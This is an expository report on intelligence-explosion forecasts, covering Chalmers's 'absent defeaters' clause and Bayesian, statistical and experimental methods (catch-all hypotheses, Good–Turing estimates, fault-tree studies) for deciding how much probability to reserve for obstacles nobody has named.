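# Unlisted obstacles in forecasts of an intelligence explosion

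## The argument for an intelligence explosion and its "absent defeaters" clause

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence in which each generation of AI systems designs a more capable one. Most people who expect one think it would end in superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than any human. The idea dates from the 1960s and for decades circulated mainly in science fiction, popular books and internet forums, but prominent AI researchers now discuss it too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) was written by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, among others, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It describes an explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, and says preliminary evidence suggests that one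 could happen.

Arguments for an intelligence explosion usually include the condition that nothing gets in the way. An obstacle is anything that would stop or delay an explosion. Forecasters commonly list some obstacles, such as a war, a ban or a shortage of computer chips. An unlisted obstacle is one that nobody had named when the forecast was made. A forecaster's reserve is the probability they set aside for unlisted obstacles.

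### From Good to Chalmers

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided, in the fuller passage in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, that the machine is docile enough to tell people how to control it. He attached no such condition to the explosion.

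Good was much less sure that anyone would build an ultraintelligent machine than that an explosion would follow if they did. In a passage collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he calls the machine's construction within the twentieth century "more probable than not". The century ended without one, which counts against that forecast but leaves his conditional prediction of an explosion untested.

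Forty-five years later the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument in steps, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step had failed. ("Singularity" is his word for an intelligence explosion.) He writes AI for machine intelligence of at least human level, AI+ for intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human, and AI++ for superintelligence, which he places at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The premises run roughly as follows:

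1. Absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.
2. Absent defeaters, AI+ will follow soon after AI.
3. Absent defeaters, AI++ will follow soon after AI+.

The conclusion is that there will be AI++ before too long, again absent defeaters.

Chalmers supports the first premise with two arguments. One is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should do it faster. He bases the second premise on how people improve software. For example, someone who has built AI by machine learning can improve the learning algorithm and run it for longer.

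The third premise is a stricter form of Good's argument. A system called AI₀ creates the first AI+ system, AI₁, which is more intelligent than AI₀ by an amount δ. If every system in the series creates a successor that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ, then enough generations will lead to superintelligence. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards it as the argument's most crucial assumption and the most promising target for opponents.

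### What counts as a defeater

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, "from manifesting their capacities to create intelligent systems". His main types are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. For example, a nuclear war might destroy the industry that AI needs, or governments might decide that an explosion would be bad and stop the research.

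The definition is narrower than it first appears. Chalmers warns that a defeater does not mean anything that would prevent a singularity, because his conclusion would then be "near-trivial", amounting to the claim that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it. At least one critic read the clause that broadly, in a commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) that glosses "absent defeaters" as absent anything that may get in the way. On Chalmers's reading, many things that could stop an explosion are not defeaters, so his conclusion is still open to dispute.

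He sorts the possible obstacles according to the three things an explosion requires: a capacity that amplifies itself, a correlation between that capacity and other abilities people care about, and systems that use the capacity.

Structural obstacles remove the capacity for self-amplification. Chalmers's most serious example is diminishing returns: a 10 per cent gain in intelligence might lead to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent. If the gains kept halving forever, every machine would remain less than 22 per cent above the starting point. With a correlation obstacle, the amplification works but stays narrow, so that programming ability rises sharply while the ability to solve scientific or social problems does not. Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters in the strict sense. For example, AI+ systems might be able to build successors but decline to, perhaps because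 their designers made them disinclined to do so.

Chalmers thought manifestation obstacles were the most serious of these and lack of motivation their most likely form, though he found it far from obvious that there would be any. In *Introduction*, his guide to a symposium on Chalmers's paper, Awret (2012) reports that the AI researcher Drew McDermott and the writer Pamela McCorduck both expected the obstacles to be structural instead.

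If self-amplification, correlation and use are together enough for an explosion, then anything that prevents an explosion must remove at least one of the three. The classification therefore has a heading for every possible obstacle, including those not yet discovered. But its list of obstacles is still far from complete, and someone who knows all the headings may have no idea how an undiscovered obstacle would work.

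Even the boundary between the headings is unclear. Suppose a company's AI system can work out a better design for its successor, but the company cannot buy enough chips to train it. One could say the system has the capacity to create the successor but circumstances prevent it from using that capacity. The shortage is then a defeater, and Chalmers's conclusion stands. One could equally say that a system without the chips never had the capacity, in which case the third premise is false. In a footnote, Chalmers calls the line "blurry" and says resource limitations might fall on either side of it. He adds that this matters little for his purposes, and his main text lists resource limitations with the defeaters.

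Forecasters have to estimate the probability that superintelligence will exist by a certain date. An unforeseen obstacle changes the answer in the same way whether it keeps a capable system from acting or means the system was never capable. The probability they reserve for unlisted obstacles must therefore cover both those that Chalmers's "absent defeaters" clause sets aside and those that would make one of his premises false.

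### Unnamed, underrated and missed obstacles

Engineers were already distinguishing "known unknowns" from "unknown unknowns" in the 1950s, half a century before US Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld made the phrases famous (Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde, 2016). Judging forecasts requires more than these two categories. *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) separates three kinds of extreme surprise, and the same division works for obstacles to an intelligence explosion.

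An obstacle may be unnamed, meaning that nobody had thought of it. It may be underrated, meaning that people had named it but judged its probability negligible. Diminishing returns, for example, would be underrated by a forecaster who read Chalmers, dismissed the worry and then saw progress slow. Or the forecaster may have missed an obstacle that others knew about. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the stock of text and other data on the internet will probably not grow fast enough to sustain the present pace of AI progress. A forecaster who had never heard of this would be surprised if their prediction failed for lack of data, even though the obstacle had already been described in print.

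The reserve should cover only obstacles that nobody has named. An underrated obstacle already on the list needs a higher probability, and forecasters can find obstacles that others have named by reading more widely or asking more people. The three kinds are easy to confuse after a failure, partly because "nobody could have known" is a more comfortable explanation than "I did not look". A historical case therefore supports a large reserve only if the record shows that nobody had named the obstacle beforehand.

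It is also unclear how specifically an obstacle must be named to count as listed. Chalmers mentioned limits on energy, on money and on "other social resources". If a shortage of training data ended progress, readers could disagree about whether he had named it, and the more generously they read, the rarer unlisted obstacles would look. A sensible test is whether the earlier description was definite enough for someone to have estimated the obstacle's probability or checked for it. "Resource limitations" on its own probably fails this test.

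### Delay, prevention and the deadline

Some obstacles would permanently prevent superintelligence, such as a hard upper limit on intelligence just above the human level, while others would only delay it. The date in a forecast determines which obstacles the forecaster needs to worry about.

Chalmers defined "before long" generously as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades, and he relied heavily on these timescales when answering critics. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he responded to the objection that AI was still far from human level by saying that the distance might cast doubt on human-level AI within years, and perhaps within decades, but did little to undermine his claim about centuries. He answered the objection that the brain may be too complex to emulate by adding time. He expected simulations of individual cells and their connections by the end of this century, then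 allowed another century for any remaining structure and one more for the body and its environment. An unforeseen delay of thirty years hardly matters on these timescales, so the forecast can be false only if an obstacle prevents superintelligence altogether or delays it by centuries.

Current forecasts allow far less time. *AI 2027* is a scenario of rapid AI progress that a group of forecasters published in April 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing the scenario, and his colleagues' medians fell later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. The group, the AI Futures Project, has since moved back towards 2027. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the group's November 2026 update, according to whose title the explosion "Will Happen in 2027 After All".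 Chan and colleagues are more tentative, and cite extrapolations in which AI systems would automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

A two-year delay in building data centres would not contradict Chalmers's claim, but it could make a forecast for 2027 wrong. A forecaster should therefore reserve more probability for unlisted obstacles for a near date than for a distant one, because any obstacle that would prevent an explosion would also delay it, and many others would only delay it. Chan and colleagues define an explosion by its speed, so an obstacle that stretched the process over thirty years would prevent an explosion in their sense while leaving superintelligence possible.

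### Conditional probability, base rates and reference classes

A conditional probability is the chance of one thing, supposing that another is true. A train that leaves on time may have a 95 per cent chance of arriving on time, but if trains on that line seldom leave on time, the overall chance of arriving on time may be much lower. Good's "unquestionably" and Chalmers's conclusion are both conditional in this way. Prinz (2013), a philosopher who commented on Chalmers's paper, concluded that how likely AI++ is depends on how likely defeaters are.

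If a defeater would rule out superintelligence by the date in question, the relation is a simple product, in which the upright bar means "supposing":

P(superintelligence) = P(no defeater) × P(superintelligence | no defeater)

To use invented numbers, a forecaster who has considered only the named obstacles might put the first factor at 0.8 and the second at 0.9, which gives 0.72. She then allows for obstacles nobody has named. She lowers the first factor to 0.7 because some of these would be defeaters, and the second to 0.8 because others would falsify a premise. The product is now 0.56, so two modest allowances have brought a fairly confident forecast close to even odds. If she had allowed only for unlisted defeaters, the product would have been 0.63.

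Published figures often depend on an unstated condition of this kind. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, built a mathematical model of AI research and ran it many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. A software-driven explosion occurred in 49 per cent of the draws. That figure is a probability only on the condition that the model includes everything that matters, because no draw can reflect an obstacle that the equations leave out. Chan and colleagues state their condition explicitly. In their analysis, full automation of AI research could make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half, provided that returns to research stayed at the estimated levels and "no other bottlenecks emerged". That proviso is wider than Chalmers's clause, because a bottleneck (an input or task whose slowness limits the whole process) need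 not be a defeater in his sense.

A forecaster could set the size of the reserve by counting past cases. This is more practical than giving a probability directly to the catch-all, the hypothesis that something other than the named possibilities is true, since philosophers dispute whether anyone can do so. The past cases that a forecaster compares with a new one are called the reference class, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred among them. If 20 out of 100 comparable technologies had met a barrier that nobody had named, the base rate would be 20 per cent.

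The main difficulty is deciding which cases are "comparable". Chalmers, writing in 2010, looked to the history of AI, where he saw a long run of optimistic predictions followed by disappointment, and he thought those failures should make people revise their expectations. Chan and colleagues report that by 2026 AI systems were writing most of the code inside the companies that build them, and a reference class that includes the years since 2010 looks much less discouraging. Nuclear reactors, new drugs and computer chips would each give a different rate again.

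Evidence is needed to determine how much probability a forecast should reserve for unlisted obstacles, and whether reserving that much would only slightly reduce confidence in a prediction of superintelligence or leave that confidence unjustified.

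## Can a probability be given to possibilities nobody has thought of?

A forecaster who reserves probability for unlisted obstacles assigns a number to something she cannot describe. In *The “catch-all” factor*, a 1962 exchange among statisticians, Barnard gave an early reason to distrust such numbers. He argued that probabilities sum to one only over a complete list of possibilities, and that nobody can ever list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data.

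Leonard Savage replied that anyone can complete the list by adding "something else" at the bottom. He thought its probability was perhaps poorly defined but usually "definitely very small". Dennis Lindley called the objection a red herring. When he gave a hypothesis a probability, he meant its probability among the hypotheses people had suggested so far, and if somebody thought of a brilliant new one, he would add it. M. S. Bartlett objected that Lindley's probability for the new hypothesis would then be zero one day and above zero the next. Lindley answered that it was never zero, because he reserved a probability ε for other hypotheses and his stated figures applied to the remaining 1 − ε.

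Barnard objected to the symbol ε because mathematicians usually use it for a quantity too small to matter. He said the quantity might be anything up to 1, and that the "choice of letter has an emotional significance". Lindley said he did not care what its value was as long as it was not 1.

A forecaster has to take account of ε, the probability that something outside her list gets in the way. If she gives an explosion a probability of 0.8 provided that nothing unlisted gets in the way, her overall probability is 0.76 when ε is 0.05 and only 0.4 when ε is 0.5. Lindley could ignore ε because he was comparing listed hypotheses with one another, and the same factor of 1 − ε applies to all of them.

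Barnard also denied that probabilities conditional on different lists are comparable. He imagined judging two pennies, each against its own set of alternatives, and finding a probability of one third that each was unbiased. Lindley said a third meant the same in both cases and he would bet at 2 to 1. Barnard replied that Lindley would do so only if he knew the condition was true. A speaker identified as Good, presumably I. J. Good, suggested a conditional bet, which is off if the condition fails, but Barnard said this was not what people were aiming at. E. S. Pearson said that people commonly start out knowing perfectly well that their probabilities are conditional, then forget it when they reach the answer. Readers can easily forget that Tadepalli's figure of 49 per cent is conditional too. Another model with different omissions might also produce 49 per cent without deserving the same confidence.

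### Taking probability from the catch-all

Savage had already called "something else" a catch-all, and in 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony brought the idea into a Bayesian account of scientific inference. Bayesians treat degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them by Bayes's rule. They multiply each hypothesis's prior (its probability before the evidence) by its likelihood (the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true), then rescale the results to sum to one.

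Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that* (Romanovskiy 2022), a master's thesis in logic at the University of Amsterdam, gives the example of general relativity, which no nineteenth-century physicist had considered. A physicist whose probabilities already summed to one without it would have had to give it zero on first hearing of it, and no observation could have raised that probability. A catch-all hypothesis avoids this by reserving some probability for theories nobody has thought of, although Shimony himself advised against putting a number on it.

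Wesley Salmon explained in 1990 that the likelihood of the evidence given the catch-all was so hard to find because the catch-all is a hypothesis in name only. It stands for everything scientists are not taking seriously, including ideas they have not had. Romanovskiy quotes Salmon's complaint about "the utter intractability of the likelihood on the catchall". Barnard had already made the same point by asking how probable it is that a penny comes up heads, given "something else".

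John Earman described in 1992 how a catch-all would work if it had a probability. The initial probability of any new hypothesis is "shaved off" the catch-all, and the older hypotheses keep theirs. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.5 to an explosion happening by a certain year, 0.2 to named obstacle A, 0.1 to named obstacle B and 0.2 to the catch-all. Each obstacle's figure is the chance that it will be the first to stop the explosion or delay it past the deadline, so the possibilities do not overlap. If a colleague then names another obstacle, C, and the forecaster gives it 0.05, the catch-all falls to 0.15 and the other figures stay the same.

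| Possibility | With catch-all, before C | With catch-all, after C | No catch-all, before C | No catch-all, after C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.59375 |
| Obstacle A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.2375 |
| Obstacle B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.11875 |
| Obstacle C | – | 0.05 | – | 0.05 |
| Catch-all | 0.2 | 0.15 | – | – |

With a catch-all, the forecaster takes the 0.05 for C out of the reserve, and the probability of an explosion stays at 0.5. Without one, she has to divide her first three figures by 0.8 to make them sum to one, so her forecast of an explosion starts higher, at 0.625. She then has to take C's share from the explosion and the two older obstacles, which lowers the forecast to about 0.59.

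If colleagues named five such obstacles one after another, the forecast without a catch-all would fall to about 0.48 solely because people had thought harder. A forecaster who expects them to keep thinking of obstacles can predict this decline, so she has reason to lower her figure now.

Earman was nevertheless dissatisfied with shaving off. Each new hypothesis takes its probability from what remains in the catch-all, so later ones start with less and less until they have no real chance. In the example, four obstacles at 0.05 each would empty the catch-all. Earman also thought the method could not describe a scientific revolution. Einstein's special theory of relativity drew belief away from the rival theories of Lorentz and Abraham, whereas shaving off leaves the rivals' probabilities unchanged. Similarly, if C were a newly proved limit on how far machines can improve themselves, the forecaster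 might want to give it 0.6. The catch-all holds only 0.2, so the other 0.4 would have to come from the explosion and the older obstacles.

### Leaving the amount open

Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn avoid the first of these difficulties by not giving the catch-all a numerical probability. In their open-minded Bayesianism, which Romanovskiy defends, the catch-all's prior is an unspecified number τ between 0 and 1, and its likelihood is unspecified too. They multiply the prior of every listed hypothesis by 1 − τ. This factor cancels when the probability of one listed hypothesis is divided by that of another, so scientists can still say, for example, that one is ten times as probable as the other.

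In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes in a restaurant for salmonella. She thinks each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection if the kitchen follows the rules and a 20 per cent chance if it does not. All five tests are positive. The probability of this is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or about one in three thousand, for a careless one. If she gave the two hypotheses equal priors, the careless kitchen is now more than three million times as probable as the careful one. But the result was very unlikely on either hypothesis, which leads her to think of a third, that somebody contaminated the test strips and made five positives certain. If she gives this hypothesis the same prior as the others, it is 3,125 times as probable as the careless kitchen.

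Her favoured hypothesis has gone from near certainty to a probability of about 0.0003, relative to the hypotheses she has listed, although she has tested no more dishes. This partly answers Earman's point about revolutions. The ratio between the probabilities of the careless and the careful kitchen has not changed.

The rule that such ratios stay fixed when someone thinks of a new possibility is known as reverse Bayesianism, after work by Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø. The forecaster above followed it in both versions of her calculation, keeping the explosion, A and B at 5 to 2 to 1 before and after C. Philosophers disagree about whether the rule always holds. It looks wrong when the new possibility carries information about the old ones. Suppose A is a government ban, B is a chip shortage, and C is a refusal by insurers to cover data centres after a serious accident. Thinking of C might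 remind the forecaster that governments also react to accidents, and she would then raise the probability of A relative to B. Romanovskiy gives other counterexamples and concludes that the rule has exceptions, but he still uses it as one step in a more general procedure.

Open-minded Bayesianism is useful to a scientist who wants to know which of the available theories is best, but much less useful to someone who has to say whether an explosion will happen. If τ is unspecified, the forecaster in the example can say that an explosion is two and a half times as probable as being stopped by A. But the probability of an explosion is 0.625 × (1 − τ), which could be anything between 0 and 0.625. She would do better to give a range. If she is confident that τ, the probability of the catch-all, is between 0.1 and 0.4, her probability of an explosion is between about 0.38 and 0.56.

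### Knowing about a catch-all without knowing what is in it

A range still needs some basis. De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that it can have one, because people can know a good deal about a catch-all without knowing its content. Many philosophers have assumed otherwise, on the grounds that nobody can judge the probability of a hypothesis without knowing what it is. De Canson imagines someone who has been given a wrapped book, has never heard of short stories, and can think only of novels and poetry. If the friend who gave it loves experimental literature, "something else" may well be the best guess. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many theories her predecessors abandoned can expect today's theories to be abandoned too, without knowing what will replace them.

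Naming a hypothesis does not always make it easier to judge. De Canson supposes that a physicist tells her the candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry and quantum gravity. With no training in physics, she understands these no better than she understands "other". If Bayesians could not assign probabilities to hypotheses that are hard to judge, they would have to exclude many that they can name.

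Romanovskiy argues against giving the catch-all a probability. He compares it to a container of names. Nobody knows how big the container is, how many names it holds or what they are, and even someone who read the names would not know what they stood for. Scientists judge a theory's initial plausibility partly by its simplicity and scope, and he doubts that they can do this for a theory whose content they do not know. Bayesians often define degrees of belief by how a person would bet, but a person might consistently refuse to bet on the seventh theory that physicists will propose after the present one, and Romanovskiy thinks "I have no idea" is a reasonable answer.

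He makes an exception for high-level science, where the record of overturned theories gives some reason for a high prior on the catch-all. He doubts that this extends to smaller questions, such as whether syphilis came to Europe from the Americas. His everyday example is a woman wondering where she will be taken for dinner. If it is her anniversary and she expects a surprise, she can reasonably bet on somewhere she has not thought of. On an ordinary evening, she may have no basis for judging how likely that is.

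These positions are compatible, because de Canson needs only some catch-alls to be open to judgement, and Romanovskiy concludes only that some are not. The question for this report is whether a forecast about AI is more like the example of the anniversary or that of the ordinary evening. If earlier technologies often ran into problems that nobody had named beforehand, forecasters have the kind of evidence de Canson describes, and they can use it without knowing what the next problem will be.

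She also cannot avoid the question by declining to bet. Suppose she publishes a probability of 0.7 for an explosion and assigns the other 0.3 to the named obstacles. She has given the catch-all a probability of zero, even if she didn't mean to. Anyone who gives an unconditional probability for an explosion has at least set an upper limit on the probability left for the catch-all.

A forecaster's task is easier than a scientist's in one important respect. To know how far an observation supports her theory, a physicist has to consider how probable that observation would be if the theory were false, including in ways nobody has imagined. Sometimes this is simple. If the hypothesis is that Mary is pregnant and the evidence is a positive test, the catch-all alternative is just that she is not pregnant, and the test's false positive rate gives the probability of a positive result in that case.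 But when the hypothesis is the Standard Model of particle physics and the evidence is a rare particle decay, Romanovskiy can find nothing that gives the corresponding probability.

The forecaster can do without this likelihood. To reach 0.5 she subtracted 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 from 1, and the last of these was only the chance that some unlisted obstacle would stop or delay an explosion. She did not have to know how many such obstacles there are, how they work or what anyone would observe beforehand. A builder who adds 15 per cent to a budget for contingencies is in the same position. Salmon's complaint, as Romanovskiy quotes it, was about the likelihood, so it does not directly touch her. (De Canson's quotation of the same passage has "probability" in square brackets at that point, which makes the complaint look broader.)

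Some of this advantage disappears as evidence comes in. Suppose AI progress stays on trend for another year. The forecaster should reduce her reserve if an unlisted obstacle would probably have appeared by then. If such obstacles would appear only when AI systems approached human ability, she learns very little from that year. To decide which case applies, she has to estimate how probable a year of steady progress is given an obstacle she cannot describe, which is the same problem the scientist faced.

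### The record of missed alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford gives a reason for making the reserve large. In work published in 2006, he examined episodes in which scientists eliminated every theory they could think of except one and concluded that the remaining theory was true. Later scientists took seriously, and often preferred, theories that the earlier ones had never conceived. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, sets out the inference that because past scientists typically failed to conceive of alternatives to their favourite theories, present scientists probably fail as well. On this reasoning, nobody should believe today's best theories insofar as they rest on elimination.

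Magnus points out that this is a generalisation about what scientists manage to think of, whereas the older argument from the history of science rests on how often theories turn out false. That makes it easier to carry over to forecasting. Somebody who finds each known obstacle to an explosion unlikely and concludes that nothing will stop it is also reasoning by elimination. Such reasoning can be sound when the list of possibilities is known to be complete. If one of five people in a secluded manor committed a murder and four have alibis, the fifth did it, because the detective knows that nobody else was in the house. No forecaster has a comparable guarantee that the list of obstacles is complete.

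Ruhmkorff, in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, works out what a large catch-all does to this kind of reasoning. When evidence rules out one hypothesis, Bayes's rule shares its probability among the survivors in proportion to what they already have, and the catch-all gets its share. The highest probability that hypothesis H can reach by the elimination of named rivals is therefore

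P(H) / (P(H) + P(catch-all)).

In the running example this limit is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. A forecaster who proved that obstacles A and B would never occur could not give the explosion a higher probability without evidence against the catch-all. If the catch-all were as probable as the explosion, the limit would be one half.

Ruhmkorff does not think that Stanford's history justifies so large a catch-all. At most, he argues, it shows that people are bad at noticing alternatives when alternatives exist. It does not show that there probably are any. The distinction carries over to obstacles:

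P(unlisted obstacle) = P(a further obstacle exists) × P(everyone misses it | it exists),

where a further obstacle means one outside the current list that would stop or delay the explosion. Suppose people miss nine in ten of these. If the chance that there is one to miss is 0.6, the reserve should be 0.54. If the chance is only 0.1, the reserve should be 0.09, and the people making the forecast may be equally blind in both cases. Stanford's evidence bears on the blindness. To estimate the other factor, a forecaster would need a sample that includes projects in which nobody had missed anything, and cases picked because someone had missed something cannot provide it.

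Stanford is mainly concerned with whether serious rival theories remain unconceived, and a theory can be a serious rival without being true, but an unlisted obstacle affects the forecast only if it occurs in time and with enough force. The record he presents is therefore better evidence that lists of obstacles are incomplete than that the missing obstacles would be decisive.

It does cast doubt on one step in the worked example, where the forecaster lowered her catch-all from 0.2 to 0.15 after a colleague pointed out C, as though one fewer surprise remained. Ruhmkorff notes that discovering a better theory nobody had conceived might instead be a reason to raise the catch-all, because it is new evidence of how much people overlook. The lower figure may be right if C was an obscure effect that took specialists years to find, but if the colleague thought of it quickly, the forecaster should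 wonder what else she has missed.

### When a failed search is evidence

A hard search that finds nothing should also be some evidence that there is nothing to find. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) asked whether scientists may trust a theory more because long, energetic efforts have failed to produce a rival. Particle physicists had reasoned this way about the Higgs mechanism. They expected experiments at the Large Hadron Collider to find some version of it because they believed nothing else could account for the data they had.

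The central variable in the proof is the number of alternatives, which nobody knows. If there are fewer alternatives, a search for them is more likely to fail, and the theory scientists already hold is more likely to be adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. A failed search therefore makes small numbers more probable, which raises the probability that the theory is adequate. Dawid and colleagues assume that the failure affects this probability only through the number of alternatives, and that this number is independent of how hard the problem is. The result holds even for someone who suspects there are infinitely many alternatives, as long as she is not certain of it. But the proof shows only that the probability rises, and the size of the increase depends on the probabilities each person starts with.

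For obstacles the size is easy to work out. Let r be the reserve before a search and s the chance that the search would have found an unlisted obstacle if there was one. If the search finds nothing, Bayes's rule gives

new reserve = r(1 − s) / (1 − rs).

If the reserve starts at 0.2, a search that had a 0.9 chance of success but finds nothing lowers it to about 0.02, while one that had a 0.1 chance lowers it only to 0.18. The main difficulty is judging s, the chance of success, and the searchers may not be the best people to do it.

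Dawid and colleagues recognise that a search may also fail because the problem is too difficult for the people working on it. A failed search makes this explanation more probable too, sometimes by more than it supports the theory. Suppose unlisted obstacles are equally likely to be easy to foresee, with s at 0.9, or hard to foresee, with s at 0.1. One empty search lowers the reserve from 0.2 to about 0.11. A second search by the same methods lowers it only to 0.09, because nearly all the obstacles that the first search would have missed are hard to foresee. If s were 0.5 for every obstacle, the second search would lower the reserve to 0.06. Repeating a search therefore adds little evidence unless the new searchers can see things that the earlier ones could not.

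A failed search for obstacles would therefore justify a small reserve only if the search met some demanding conditions. It should last a long time and include people who know practical matters such as chip manufacturing, electricity supply and regulation, as well as AI researchers. The searchers should gain, or at least not lose, by finding an obstacle. Ruhmkorff similarly requires long stability despite vigorous attempts to find rivals, with funding for people who hold unpopular views, before believing that scientists have run out of serious alternatives. It would also help to test the method on past projects by giving searchers only the information available at the start and counting how many of the later obstacles they name.

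The independence assumption is harder to satisfy. Some obstacles might arise only in systems far more capable than today's, where obstacles are also hardest to foresee. If most of the reserve is for such obstacles, a search today that finds nothing should hardly change it.

Searches for obstacles have found at least one, the shortage of training data that Chan and colleagues describe, that was not clearly on Chalmers's 2010 list. A forecaster could begin to use the No Alternatives Argument once independent groups kept finding only obstacles already on the list.

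### Counting the kinds seen only once

While new entries are still turning up, the rate at which they appear is informative. Statisticians have a simple way of using it, called the Good–Turing estimate. I. J. Good, who also wrote about the ultraintelligent machine, published it in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the basic idea.

Suppose a researcher has records of 50 setbacks in past technology projects and sorts them by kind. Some kinds, such as a supplier's bankruptcy, occur many times, but 10 kinds occur only once. How likely is the next setback to be of a kind not in the records?

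The researcher can find out how often this would have happened with the setbacks she already has. She takes one record out and checks whether its kind appears among the other 49. She puts it back and does the same with the next, until she has tried all 50. A record looks new in this test only if it is the sole example of its kind, and that is true of 10 of them. So 10 times out of 50, the setback she removed would have been a surprise to someone who had seen only the rest. One more setback should make little difference to this rate, and the estimated chance that the next is of a new kind is about 10/50, or 0.2. In general, the estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. (Laplace's rule, by comparison, estimates the chance of an event whose kind is already known.)

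The Good–Turing estimate of 0.2 is the chance that the next setback, if there is one, will be of a new kind. The chance that a new kind of setback ends the project is different, because most setbacks are not fatal. If one in ten of the new kinds is fatal, each setback has a 0.02 chance of being both new and fatal. Assuming that setbacks are independent and the rates stay the same, a project that meets three setbacks has about a 6 per cent chance of being stopped by a new kind, and a project that meets thirty has about a 45 per cent chance, although the Good–Turing estimate is the same for both. To estimate the chance of failure, a forecaster would also need to know how many setbacks to expect and how serious they tend to be.

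A kind of obstacle that is missing from the records is not necessarily unlisted. An international ban on AI research may never have occurred in any of the 50 projects, but forecasters have been naming it for years. Its probability belongs with the named obstacles, so a forecaster who used the whole 0.2 for the reserve would count it twice.

The estimate is also reliable only if the next setback is a random draw from the same population as the recorded ones. This might be roughly true if the 50 recorded setbacks came from building bridges and the next project is another bridge. It is much more doubtful if they came from building reactors, aircraft and software and the next project is a self-improving AI system, which may produce new kinds of trouble at a different rate. The estimate will also be too high if people record mainly the strange setbacks and forget the routine ones, because too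 many kinds will then appear only once.

Even with perfect records, the estimate depends on how finely the researcher sorts them. She might file a transformer shortage, a refused grid connection and a drought at a hydroelectric dam as three kinds of setback or put them all under "power supply". The estimate would be 1 if she treated all 50 setbacks as different kinds, because each kind would then occur once, and 0 if she filed them all under "resource limitations".

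## Experiments on how people estimate "all other causes"

Engineers use fault trees to set out the ways a system can fail. Each branch stands for one kind of cause, and a last branch often covers everything else. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people give that last branch enough probability when important causes are missing from the tree.

Their example was a car that fails to start. The full tree had six named branches, each with more specific faults beneath it, and a seventh for "all other problems". The researchers asked 93 people how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Two other groups, of 29 and 26 people, did the same with trees that lacked three of the named branches. The average answers, as proportions, were as follows.

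| Cause | Full list | First short list | Second short list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0.264 | 0.432 | – |
| Starting system | 0.195 | – | 0.357 |
| Fuel system | 0.193 | 0.309 | – |
| Ignition system | 0.144 | – | 0.343 |
| Engine | 0.076 | 0.116 | – |
| Mischief or vandalism | 0.051 | – | 0.073 |
| All other problems | 0.078 | 0.140 | 0.227 |

Leaving the starting system off the list doesn't make it less likely to fail, so people with the first short list should have given "all other problems" the 0.078 from the full list plus the shares of the three missing branches, or 0.468. They gave it 0.140. On the second short list, the figure should have been 0.611, but it was 0.227. Most of the missing probability went to the causes that were still listed. The battery's share rose from 0.264 to 0.432, although the short list gave no new information about batteries.

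The researchers also told people to think about how complete the list was. This raised the figure for "all other problems", but not nearly enough. Professional mechanics did better than laypeople but still fell well short. They had 15 years' experience on average and certainly knew about ignition systems, yet those given a short list put "all other problems" at 0.22. The answers of mechanics given the full list implied it should have been 0.44.

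The size of the error depended on which branches the researchers removed, so a forecaster can't infer from it that she should double or triple her reserve. They removed causes that people with the full list blamed for 39 or 53 per cent of failures. If they had removed only vandalism, the largest possible shortfall would have been much smaller. Like Stanford's history of missed theories, the experiment shows how much people overlook when there is something to miss, because the researchers deliberately left causes out.

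A forecaster who has collected every obstacle in the literature is more like the people who saw the full list. Those people assigned 0.078 to causes outside it. The experiment can't show whether that was too low, because it compares one group's opinions with another's.

### Why the missing causes get too little

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested three explanations. The first is availability. People judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind, and they may not think of one that isn't on the page. The second is ambiguity. Someone who sees no branch for the ignition system might count a bad spark plug under "engine", so he has put the fault in a different category rather than forgotten it. The third is credibility. People may assume that whoever drew up the list included everything important. To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow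 varied how credible their cover story was and separately observed which causes people could think of.

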